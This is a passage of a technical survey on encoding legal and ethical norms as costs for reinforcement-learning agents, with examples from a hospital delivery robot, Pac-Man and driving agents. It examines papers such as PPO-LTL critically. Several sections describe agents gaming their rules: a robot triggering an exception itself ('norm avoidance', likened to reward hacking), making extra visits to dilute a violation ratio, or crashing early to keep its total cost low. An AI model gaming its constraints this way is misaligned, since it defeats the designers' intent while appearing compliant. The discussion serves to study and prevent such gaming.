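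Another way to encourage repair is to refund part of the entry cost when the robot leaves. A full refund would make a repaired entry as good as no entry. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) describes a situation with a compensated violation as still legal but less ideal than one without the violation. The refund must therefore be smaller than the entry cost.

### A quota of entries

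Suppose the robot can save time on any delivery by cutting through the ward's entrance, which takes one step inside and earns an extra reward of 1. Each further step inside earns 0.5, because the robot can collect empty trays. Every step inside has a cost of 1, so entering earns more reward per unit of cost than staying. With a budget of 0.05 per delivery, the best policy enters the ward on 5 per cent of deliveries and always leaves after one step. If the staff accept several kinds of repair, such as cleaning the wheels or notifying a nurse, the robot will choose the one that reduces its reward the least.

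A single budget doesn't guarantee the repair itself. If each further step earns 2, a stay of ten steps earns 19 at a cost of 10. The robot then gains more from making such stays on 0.5 per cent of deliveries, which adds 0.095 to its average reward, than from making short entries on 5 per cent, which adds 0.05.

Separate budgets solve this problem, for example 0.05 for entries and 0 for further steps. But if the ward door sometimes jams, a zero budget for further steps may rule out every entry, including accidental ones that the robot can't rule out. The second budget then has to be positive, and its meaning depends on the first. If the robot enters on 5 per cent of deliveries and may overstay on 1 per cent, it can ignore the duty to leave after one entry in five. The staff might prefer to limit that share directly:

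E[entries without immediate exit] ≤ 0.1 · E[entries]

Both sides are linear in the occupancy measure, so this is an ordinary CMDP constraint. However, the robot can meet it by entering the ward more often. One overstay in five entries breaks the limit but one in ten satisfies it, so a robot that has overstayed once in five entries could comply by making five more visits without overstaying. Such a limit also needs a separate budget on entries.

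The staff probably wrote the second duty for a robot that enters the ward by mistake. If entries are budgeted, the robot may also enter deliberately within that budget, as long as it then fulfils the duty. The designer can prevent this by setting separate budgets for deliberate and accidental entries, as for the wet corridor.

During training, a robot that obeys the first duty well gets little practice at the second. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests such duties by forcing the agent to make the forbidden move and checking whether the second duty holds from the resulting state. In a simulator, a designer can likewise start some training runs inside the ward with the automaton in "entered". The estimate that sets λ must exclude the costs of those runs, as it does for replayed steps.

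### Permissions as exceptions

The designer encodes the permission to enter when a nurse calls by adding a state "called", in which "ward" has no cost. The automaton moves there when the nurse calls and returns when the robot leaves the ward. Neither the prohibition nor the duty to leave applies while the automaton is in this state.

A permission can't have a cost of its own because no run can violate it. For example, a robot that may enter once a nurse has called complies whether it enters or stays outside. A cost for entering would take the permission away, and a cost for staying outside would turn it into an obligation. A permission's only effect is to change when the costs of other norms apply.

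A weak permission doesn't need a state. The automaton gives a cost of 0 both to acts that someone explicitly allowed and to acts that nobody considered, and the difference matters only when the rules change. If the hospital later bans robots from the whole floor, the weak permission to use the hall on that floor disappears, while the nurse's call may still count as an exception. An engineer who has only the compiled automaton can't tell which zero costs to keep.

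Neufeld and colleagues handle an exception to a prohibition by adding a reward that cancels the penalty, without changing the prohibition's automaton. In their simulated game, a merchant may not take wood from trees unless it has none. Taking wood has a penalty of 100, and taking wood without having any also gives a reward of 100, so the first load has no net penalty. The trained merchant took wood exactly once. In a CMDP, this method works only if the penalty and the reward belong to the same constraint, because with separate budgets a permitted act would still use up the prohibition's budget. The two signals must also match exactly, because if a faulty sensor reported the exception twice, the extra reward would offset a real violation.

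Exceptions give an agent a new way to avoid costs. If the robot can ring the nurse's bell itself, it can suspend the prohibition at any time. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. In his system, which he tests on simulated taxis, advisors weigh arguments for and against applying a norm in each situation, and the agent learns from their verdicts. His tests of norm avoidance vary whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable, and whether the agent could also reach its goal while fully complying. In some tests, the agent has to make the norm inapplicable to reach a second, separate goal, which makes avoidance harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

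A budget doesn't prevent norm avoidance, since the recorded cost is zero while the exception applies. The designer could make the automaton enter "called" only for calls that the robot did not cause, provided its input events record who rang the bell.

Whoever writes a rule also has to foresee every exception. If a fire breaks out in the ward and only the robot can bring an extinguisher, the automaton above still assigns a cost to entering. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) proposes a method that treats norms as products of human values and permits a violation if those values justify it.

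### "Thou shalt" and "you will"

Governatori doubts that temporal logic can represent such norms properly. He uses a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

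Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for the first violation, collecting the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect that information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed.

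His formalisation treats "forbidden" as "never happens". Since deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, "permitted" becomes "eventually happens". The third section then turns into two formulas:

G ¬personal → G ¬medical

F personal → F medical

The first formula is trivially true because the organisation collected personal information, and the second is true because it collected both kinds. The formulas for the other sections are also true, so the organisation would pass a compliance check, with its illegal collection treated as the permission it lacked.

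Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the example only refutes the translation of "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They leave permission out and classify whole runs instead. With "order" for a court order in force, their three classes are, slightly simplified:

- fully compliant: G (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- weakly compliant: F (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G ((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G (¬order → ¬medical)
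- violating: F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The organisation's run is violating, because it collected medical information without an order.

Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats one formalisation, not LTL as such. He still objects that people must work out which runs are legal before they can write the formulas. The reply illustrates this, because the act's third section refers to a permission, whereas the formulas refer to the court order on which that permission depends. If legislators made consent a second ground for collecting personal information, the third section would still apply as worded, but someone would have to rewrite all three formulas. The reply is good enough for an automaton-defined cost, which only requires a classification of runs. The objection then concerns the work of keeping that classification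 up to date.

In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) uses a theorem prover to do this work and supervise the learning agent. Neufeld and colleagues later wrote that the method takes a lot of computation, because the prover must reason again each time the agent reaches a new state, and that it leaves out norms about time.

The repair formulas use "F destroy", a liveness requirement with no deadline. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real norm would set a time limit. One act of destruction also repairs any number of earlier collections, whereas a cost per violation would count each collection separately.

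### Penalties for violations

Much of the learning work on norms builds on the restraining bolt, named after a device that enforces obedience in *Star Wars* droids. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority supplements the agent's task reward with rewards for satisfying temporal formulas. The formulas may refer to different features of the world from those the agent uses.

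Neufeld and colleagues found that rewarding compliance causes problems when norms are conditional. The merchant complies with "take no wood from trees" at every step when it is not near a tree, so it can earn the reward just by prolonging the run. In their example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward per step had to exceed 103.1 to keep the merchant from taking wood, but stay below 60.0 to keep it from lingering in a dangerous area and making futile attempts to escape, so no reward could do both. They therefore penalise violations instead, as automaton-defined costs do, but with fixed penalties rather than a budget.

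One test of a contrary-to-duty obligation uses a map where bandits attack a merchant in dangerous areas. The merchant must avoid these areas (penalty 5) and, if attacked, must give up its goods instead of fighting (penalty 120). The experimenters forced the merchant through one dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it gave up its goods there and then avoided a second area, although the route through the second area offered more resources. If the automaton had stayed in its violated state after the first area, the penalty would have been the same on either route, and the merchant would not have avoided the second area. The results are single trajectories on a small map, so they don't show how reliably the method works.

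Neufeld and colleagues credit Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) with an earlier method that resolves conflicts between norms in LTL by temporarily suspending a norm in a similar way. The method requires a model of the environment, and the 2018 work doesn't discuss permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations.

Choosing penalties by trial and error becomes difficult when norms conflict. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) instead rank the norms and compute the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The computed penalties for the two norms about dangerous areas are 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the values chosen by hand. In another task, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but every route led through at least one. The merchant circled near its home until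 time ran out when only the norm about avoiding dangerous areas was in force, but crossed one dangerous area and avoided the other when both norms were.

The computed penalties in that task were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. Presumably the smaller penalty is enough because the task reward also favours reaching the market. The penalties therefore don't measure importance and, like any fixed penalty, depend on the task reward. Computing them for these two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

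A separate value estimate for each norm lets the designer switch norms on and off without retraining. In one test, the permission to take a first load of wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then took none from the others.

### Norms in Pac-Man

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the exact computation with a search over penalties, so that neural networks can learn the norms in larger problems. The test is a small version of Pac-Man with two ghosts. For a short time after eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can earn 200 points by eating a ghost. The basic norm forbids eating ghosts. Other norms permit eating the blue ghost, require Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, or require it to give up a turn after eating one.

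The table shows averages over 20 trained policies with 10,000 games each. The algorithms are PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks. The deadline for eating a ghost takes priority over the prohibition.

| Norms | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games with missed deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all ghosts counted) | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | no deadline | 839 |
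| Eat no ghosts except blue | PPO | 0.024 | no deadline | 963 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue | DQN | 0.053 | no deadline | 1,214 |
| Eat no ghosts, but one before 100 points | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 909 |
| The same, and give up a turn after eating | PPO | 1.10 | 3.3% | 1,030 |

In the last row, Pac-Man breaks the prohibition about once per game, as the deadline requires, and fails to give up its turn after only about 3 in 1,000 ghosts. However, this repair loses Pac-Man only one point. It also takes a single action, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would end a violation that keeps earning reward, like the robot's stay in the ward.

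An agent that rarely uses a permission violates nothing, so the designer has to measure its use separately from violations. With permission to eat blue ghosts, DQN agents ate 1.90 per game, about as many as without any norms, while PPO agents ate only 0.73. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

DQN did much worse than PPO when the prohibition conflicted with the deadline, and won only 18 per cent of its games. Agents that learned from images handled the prohibition and the deadline separately but failed when the two conflicted. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the decision not to eat a ghost, which makes the connection between them hard to learn.

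### Formulas that constrain the policy

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, maximise the task reward among policies that satisfy a deontic formula, instead of using penalties or budgets. In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever is true under the policies that are optimal for a second, implicit reward that represents the norms. Their algorithm improves the policy step by step while keeping the formula true. It considers only deterministic policies and may stop at a local optimum.

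For a simple prohibition, the logical constraint that Makarova and Abbas use is close to the numerical constraints of CMDPs, although they contrast the two. They write the content of obligations in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches probabilities to temporal formulas. For example, P≥0.95(G ¬ward) requires the robot to stay out of the ward with a probability of at least 95 per cent, which is the same as a budget of 0.05 on the probability of a violation. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and a wider assessment of acceptable risk.

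PCTL differs more from a budget when one probability requirement contains another:

P≥1(G (ward → P≥0.99(X ¬ward)))

This formula requires that whenever the robot is in the ward, it leaves at the next step with a probability of at least 99 per cent. This minimum applies separately to every situation in the ward, so the robot can't meet it by making extra visits and leaving promptly each time. A designer can also combine the formula with P≥0.95(G ¬ward). The duty to leave still matters then, because the robot may enter the ward in up to 5 per cent of runs.

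## Traffic rules as costs for driving agents

Traffic laws contain conditional duties, exceptions and priorities, and a driving agent shares the road with people who don't always obey them. Under Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO), a typical rule, a driver behind another vehicle must "as a rule" keep enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes.

### From a paragraph of law to a cost

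Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, start from the law, court decisions and legal commentary. They restate each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers can check, define the predicates it needs and combine these in a formula. Their version of the safe-distance rule includes an exception. If another car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the driver behind has 3 seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the distance. With shortened names, the formula is

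G ( same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O_[0,3] (cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in) → safe_distance )

The logic is metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to temporal operators. The formula O_[0,3] φ is true if φ held at least once in the last 3 seconds, and P φ is true if φ held at the previous step. The expression "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is therefore true only at the step where a cut-in begins.

The predicate "safe_distance" compares the gap with

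d_safe = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t_d

where v and v_lead are the speeds of the two cars, b and b_lead are their strongest possible decelerations, and t_d is the reaction time of the car behind. Maierhofer and colleagues set b = 10 m/s², b_lead = 10.5 m/s² and t_d = 0.3 seconds. If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres.

To turn the formula into a cost, a program computes the predicates at each step from the positions and speeds of the cars. A monitor tracks recent cut-ins, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 if the premise holds and the gap is too small. With a time step of 0.04 seconds, the monitor has to count about 75 steps. The rule applies to every nearby vehicle, so the program needs one monitor for each.

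Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of the agent and both drive at 30 m/s. The cost stays at 0 for 3 seconds, which is enough time for the agent to restore the required distance by braking gently at 0.5 m/s². If the agent doesn't brake, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step after those 3 seconds. Without this 3-second exception, other drivers could put the agent in violation at any time by cutting in, and no policy could meet a budget of zero in ordinary traffic.

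The same paragraph of law can be formalized differently. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, write each rule as G (premise → conclusion) and add the negation of every exception to the premise. Their safe-distance rule has no exception for cut-ins, so its premise is always true. They also assume a reaction time of 1 second, which would raise the required gap in the example from 11 to 32 metres. An agent that follows at 20 metres would stay within a zero budget under the first formula but violate the second at every step.

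### Thresholds for vague terms

Lawmakers leave many terms without a precise definition, which, according to Maierhofer and colleagues, allows courts to judge cases despite a lack of evidence. A monitor needs a number for each term, and the table gives some of the numbers researchers chose. The last two come from *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022).

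| Legal concept | Condition in the formula | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | more than 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |
| Dense traffic | at least 8 other vehicles within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | at least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed, with no slow vehicle ahead | Maierhofer and colleagues |
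| Braking abruptly | harder than 2 m/s² | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Stopping at a stop sign | standing still for 3 s within 1 m of the line | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Endangering another vehicle at an intersection | making it brake, or leaving a gap of less than 1 s before it arrives or 0.5 s after it has gone | Maierhofer and colleagues |

The 10 km/h comes from a court ruling about trucks, which Esterle and colleagues apply to cars for lack of another figure. Users can change most of the other numbers. Some are lenient. For example, on a stretch without a speed limit, a car alone on the road could drive at 80 km/h without "impeding the flow".

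These thresholds, like the budget, determine how much leeway the agent has. A designer can halve the recorded violations by lowering the budget or by shortening the assumed reaction time, but only lowering the budget makes the car drive more carefully. A statement that an agent meets a budget of 1 per cent therefore means little unless the thresholds are also given.

The law sometimes leaves unclear which of two rules applies. When a lane ends, the StVO requires drivers to merge alternately, but it also gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way over traffic joining it. Esterle and colleagues point out that neither rule is an exception to the other, and that courts often divide the blame after an accident. Giving each rule its own budget doesn't determine which one the car should follow.

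Researchers are also trying to automate the translation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, cites a framework that uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into MTL. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates the rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. Even when the translation is automated, someone still has to choose or approve the thresholds.

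### How often people break the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their interstate rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, evaluating each vehicle for several seconds. They found that 62.92 per cent of vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, 77.92 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 94.93 per cent avoided unnecessary braking, but 36.56 per cent obeyed all the rules. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65 per cent, and 63 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2 per cent can have broken more than one. Presumably a driver close behind another car rarely has room to speed.

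The assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer better than a person. With a realistic human reaction time, even fewer drivers would have passed. But results also depend on the traffic. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) monitored a related set of distance rules and found that violations were infrequent for the data and parameters they selected.

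Esterle and colleagues studied a merging area in Germany and another in China. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 per cent of the time in the German recordings and 4 per cent in the Chinese ones. About 1 per cent of German vehicles and more than 2 per cent of Chinese ones broke the zip-merging rule.

The violation rate for their safe lane-change rule depends heavily on the unit. Violations took up a negligible share of total time, because the rule applies only at the instant when a car crosses the line, but about one in four lane changes left too little distance to the car behind. An agent with a budget of 1 per cent of its driving time could therefore make every lane change unsafely. Limiting the share of lane changes that are unsafe would prevent this, but the agent, like the hospital robot, could then make extra safe ones to lower that share.

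The figures for stop signs have a similar problem. About 90 per cent of vehicles in the intersection recordings complied, but most never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. If 80 per cent never passed one, half of the rest would have broken the rule. Some of the violators rolled through slowly, which is clearly illegal, and others stopped on the line or just after it, which a police officer might well overlook.

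Human violation rates are a poor basis for a budget, because a car that matched the recorded drivers would follow too closely on more than a third of stretches lasting only a few seconds. The rates are more useful for testing a formula. Esterle and colleagues used them to find errors in their predicates, and note that a violation rate near 100 per cent would probably mean the formula is wrong. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that automated cars could obey the rules strictly without necessarily disturbing traffic, because they react faster than people.

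### A driving agent with a budget

Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, in *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the rules on safe distance, braking and speed as constraints. They turned highD into 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds, replaced one recorded car in each with the agent, and used 70 per cent of them for training. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the agent.

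Each step that breaks at least one rule has a cost of 1. The cost limit is 7.5, which without discounting would allow 0.3 seconds of violation per scenario. Wang and colleagues write that a limit of zero would enforce strict constraints, but that training with it did not converge in their experiments. They don't explain why, but with a limit of zero the multiplier can only rise, which may have contributed.

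Their agents use PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, and limit the conditional value-at-risk instead of the average cost. The cost critic estimates the mean V and the variance Υ of the future cost. If the cost has a normal distribution, the average over the worst share α of runs is

V + √Υ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.5 this adds 0.80 standard deviations to the mean, and for α = 0.9 it adds 0.19.

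Agents trained with either setting reached the goal in about 91 per cent of test scenarios. The more cautious agents, with α = 0.5, collided in 3.0 per cent of scenarios and the others in 1.8 per cent. This difference may be due to chance, as there were about 600 test scenarios and two training runs per setting. But more cautious agents could also collide more often, because collisions reduce the reward and are not part of the cost. All the constrained agents obeyed the combined rules more often than the recorded drivers did.

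An earlier method based on soft actor-critic reached a slightly lower total cost but left the road in 45.9 per cent of scenarios with α = 0.5. Its episodes ended sooner, leaving less time to break rules, and its cost per step was higher. A limit on total cost can therefore favour an agent that crashes early, unless the designer adds a cost for crashing or limits the rate of violations instead.

Wang and colleagues describe inputs that include the distances, relative speeds and relative accelerations of nearby cars, but not the time since the last cut-in. The agent apparently can't tell a car that cut in one second ago from one that has been ahead for a minute, although the rule treats them differently. Passing the monitor's state to the policy would solve this.

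### How PPO-LTL works

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) do pass on that state in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PPO-LTL, translates each LTL rule into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which runs alongside the environment as a monitor. When a monitor detects a violation, it issues a cost whose size depends on the weight the designer gave the rule. If a rule requires the agent to reach a goal, its monitor keeps issuing costs until the agent gets there. The program adds up the costs from all the monitors.

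The policy then improves on a mixture of advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice:

A_mix = A_r − Σ_k λ_k A_c^(k)

After each PPO update, the program adjusts each multiplier λ_k in the usual way, by comparing that rule's cost with its own limit d_k.

However, the theoretical analysis and the results use a single multiplier for the weighted sum of costs, with a single budget d = Σ w_k d_k. An agent that never breaks one rule can therefore use the whole budget on breaking another, as with the wet corridor and the fire door.

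One of their example formulas, G (intersection → F green), also unintentionally permits running a red light. They describe it as requiring that "entering an intersection is eventually followed by a green light". A car that drives through on red satisfies this as soon as the light changes. To forbid that, the formula would have to require a green light at the step when the car enters.

The violations they list for measurement are collisions, leaving the track, leaving the lane, wrong heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering. Detecting each of these requires a short memory at most, and none resembles the right-of-way rules that make traffic law hard to formalise.

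### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far training is from a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the multiplier no longer help. They measure this with two residuals, which are the changes that an exact gradient step would make to the policy and the multiplier, each divided by its learning rate. Averaged over T rounds, these satisfy

policy residual ≤ √(2(Δ + 2ΛU)/(αT)) + O(√(σ² + a² + α)) + O((M² + σ² + a²)^(1/4))

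multiplier residual ≤ √(Δ/(βT)) + O(√(U² + σ_λ² + b² + α² + M²/β)) + O((α/√β) √(M² + σ² + a²))

Here α and β are the learning rates of the policy and the multiplier, Λ is a cap on the multiplier, and Δ is the range of the Lagrangian. U is the largest possible difference between cost and budget, and M is the largest possible gradient. The symbols σ and σ_λ describe noise in the estimates, while a and b describe systematic errors, for example those caused by PPO limiting the size of its updates.

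Only the first term in each bound shrinks as training continues. The others remain even if every estimate is exact, because they depend on U and M, which are properties of the problem. The bound on the multiplier's residual is almost uninformative, because it contains a term of the same order as U and the residual can never exceed U by definition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm reliably converges to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this neighbourhood is small.

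Reaching a stationary point would not ensure compliance either. If the multiplier has reached its cap Λ and the cost is still above the budget, the multiplier can't rise further, so its residual is zero.

### Results in ZonesEnv

In the first test environment, ZonesEnv, a robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". Zhang and colleagues trained every method three times for 200,000 steps. PPO-Mask and PPO-Shielding override unsafe actions, and PPO-Lagrangian uses a multiplier without LTL rules. PPO-LTL has a cost limit of 0.05 in variant A and 0.07 in variant B.

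| Method | Reward | Wall hits | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% | none |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 ± 2.82 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | none |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0% | none |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | 0.00 |
| PPO-LTL, variant A | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL, variant B | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% | 0.0018 |

PPO-LTL hit walls at least as often as plain PPO. Wall collisions aren't a fair test of the method, since its rules concern zones, but the table doesn't show how often any agent broke those rules. Zhang and colleagues mention a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian but give no figure for PPO-LTL, so readers can't check whether PPO-LTL reduced violations of the temporal rules.

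The multipliers suggest that the constraint had little influence by the end of training. Even if variant A had incurred the same violation cost of 56.98, a multiplier of 0.0048 would have subtracted only 0.27 from a reward of about 18. Of the four limits from 0.03 to 0.10, the strictest had the most wall hits (6.7 per cent), though the differences are within the spread between runs.

### Results in CARLA

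Each method was trained three times for 100,000 steps in CARLA, a driving simulator. The limits are 0.02 for variant A and 0.1 for variant B. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two more safe-learning baselines.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Episode length | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 4,030 | 8.0 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 0.083 ± 0.111 | 9,460 | 7.3 |
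| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 0.027 ± 0.011 | 926 | 57.3 |
| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 1,338 | 38.0 |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 93 | 164.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 6,616 | 103.0 |
| PPO-LTL, variant A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 703 | 154.3 |
| PPO-LTL, variant B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 4,859 | 10.0 |

Variant A has the lowest collision rate, 45 per cent below plain PPO's. If the ± values are standard deviations over the three training runs, the difference is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The collision counts and rates are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates as events divided by steps, but plain PPO's 8 collisions in 4,030 steps would give a rate of 0.002, not the reported 0.262. They cite PPO-Shielding's 164.3 collisions as a sign of reckless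 driving, but variant A has nearly as many.

Variant B's route completion is a stronger result, because it is more than four standard errors above PPO-Lagrangian's and varies little across the three runs. But the agent still covers less than a quarter of its route. No agent in the table has learned to drive, and an agent that hardly moves has few chances to break most traffic rules.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit. Together with the two main variants, this gives results for five limits:

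| Limit | Reported cost | Final λ | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.229 ± 0.153 | 0.033 ± 0.035 |
| 0.02 (variant A) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.273 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.023 |
| 0.1 (variant B) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.395 ± 0.130 | 0.045 ± 0.059 |

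If the costs and limits are in the same unit, variant A's cost is more than twelve times its limit, and the agents with limits of 0.001 and 0.05 exceed theirs too. The paper describes the cost as an average per episode but doesn't state the unit of the limit. If the limit applied to each step, variant A's cost of 0.25 over 703 steps would be far below its limit of 0.02. The multiplier of 0.71 in the third row is evidence against a per-step limit, because a multiplier rises only when the cost the program measures exceeds the limit.

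A stricter limit doesn't reliably lower the cost or the collision rate in these results. The loosest limit has the lowest reported cost and the highest collision rate, while variant A has the highest cost and the fewest collisions per step. The cost evidently measures something other than collisions, and an operator couldn't predict from the limit how the car would drive. Variant B succeeds, but the agents at the neighbouring limits of 0.05 and 0.5 complete only 2.0 and 4.5 per cent of the route.

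Other experiments removed some of the rules. Without the rule against collisions, the collision rate was 0.159 ± 0.027, close to variant A's. Another version kept only that rule, which needs no temporal logic, and used a loose limit. It completed 26.9 per cent of the route on average, more than variant B, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.7 percentage points. Three runs per setting are too few to tell whether the temporal rules helped.

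Training with the monitors took 4 per cent longer than with plain PPO in ZonesEnv and less than 1 per cent longer in CARLA, so computing time is no obstacle to testing the method with more runs and harder rules, such as the safe distance after a cut-in.

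## Inferring rules from demonstrations

Unlike traffic law, the rules people follow when they drive a delivery robot by hand may be unwritten. An engineer who wants the robot to follow the same rules may have only recordings of their driving. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the reward and the demonstrations are known, and the task is to find the constraint that explains why the demonstrator passed up reward.

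To leave out chance for now, suppose the robot's shorter route leads straight through the wet corridor. It earns 2, and the detour earns 1. An operator always steers the loaded robot along the detour. At least three rules explain this:

- The robot must never enter the corridor.
- It must never enter the corridor after its first pick-up.
- It must never enter the corridor while carrying a parcel.

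Recordings of trips without a parcel will distinguish these rules, but more recordings of loaded trips won't. If the operator drives through the corridor before the first pick-up, the first rule is wrong. If the robot sets a parcel down and then drives through (pick, drop, wet), the first two are wrong. If the operator takes the detour even when the robot is empty, the third rule no longer explains all the lost reward.

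The operator may also have had a reason other than a rule, such as avoiding a ramp because it drains the battery. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most algorithms therefore take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If the known reward leaves out the battery, such an algorithm will infer a rule against the ramp when the operator only preferred to avoid it.

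### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume a demonstrator who favours high rewards but sometimes chooses lower ones. The probability of a run ξ with reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z if the constraint permits ξ, and 0 otherwise

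where Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted runs and β measures how consistently the demonstrator pursues reward. With β = 1 and no constraint, the operator would take the detour with probability e/(e + e²) = 0.27, and five detours in a row would have a probability of 0.0014. If the corridor is forbidden, the detour is the only route left and their probability is 1.

A constraint that permits all the demonstrations affects their probability only through Z. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing a demonstrated run, which would mean forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when the fit hardly improves. They prove that this method removes at least 63 per cent of the probability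 that the best set of the same size would remove. Another way to limit the constraint set is to penalise its size, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes.

In one experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from walks without the obstacle and then inferred forbidden cells from the walks around it. The algorithm found the middle of the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three free cells as forbidden.

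These constraints apply to single states and actions. If the state contains only the robot's position, the algorithm cannot ban the corridor once the recordings show an unloaded robot driving through it, so it also allows a loaded robot through. If the rule were known, the engineer would add the automaton state to the position, but here the algorithm has to find the automaton.

### Neural networks as constraints

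*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network that rates each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The method alternates between training a policy and updating the ratings. It trains the policy for the known reward under the current ratings, using PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. Then it raises the ratings of what the demonstrator did and lowers the ratings of what the policy did. An added term favours ratings near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

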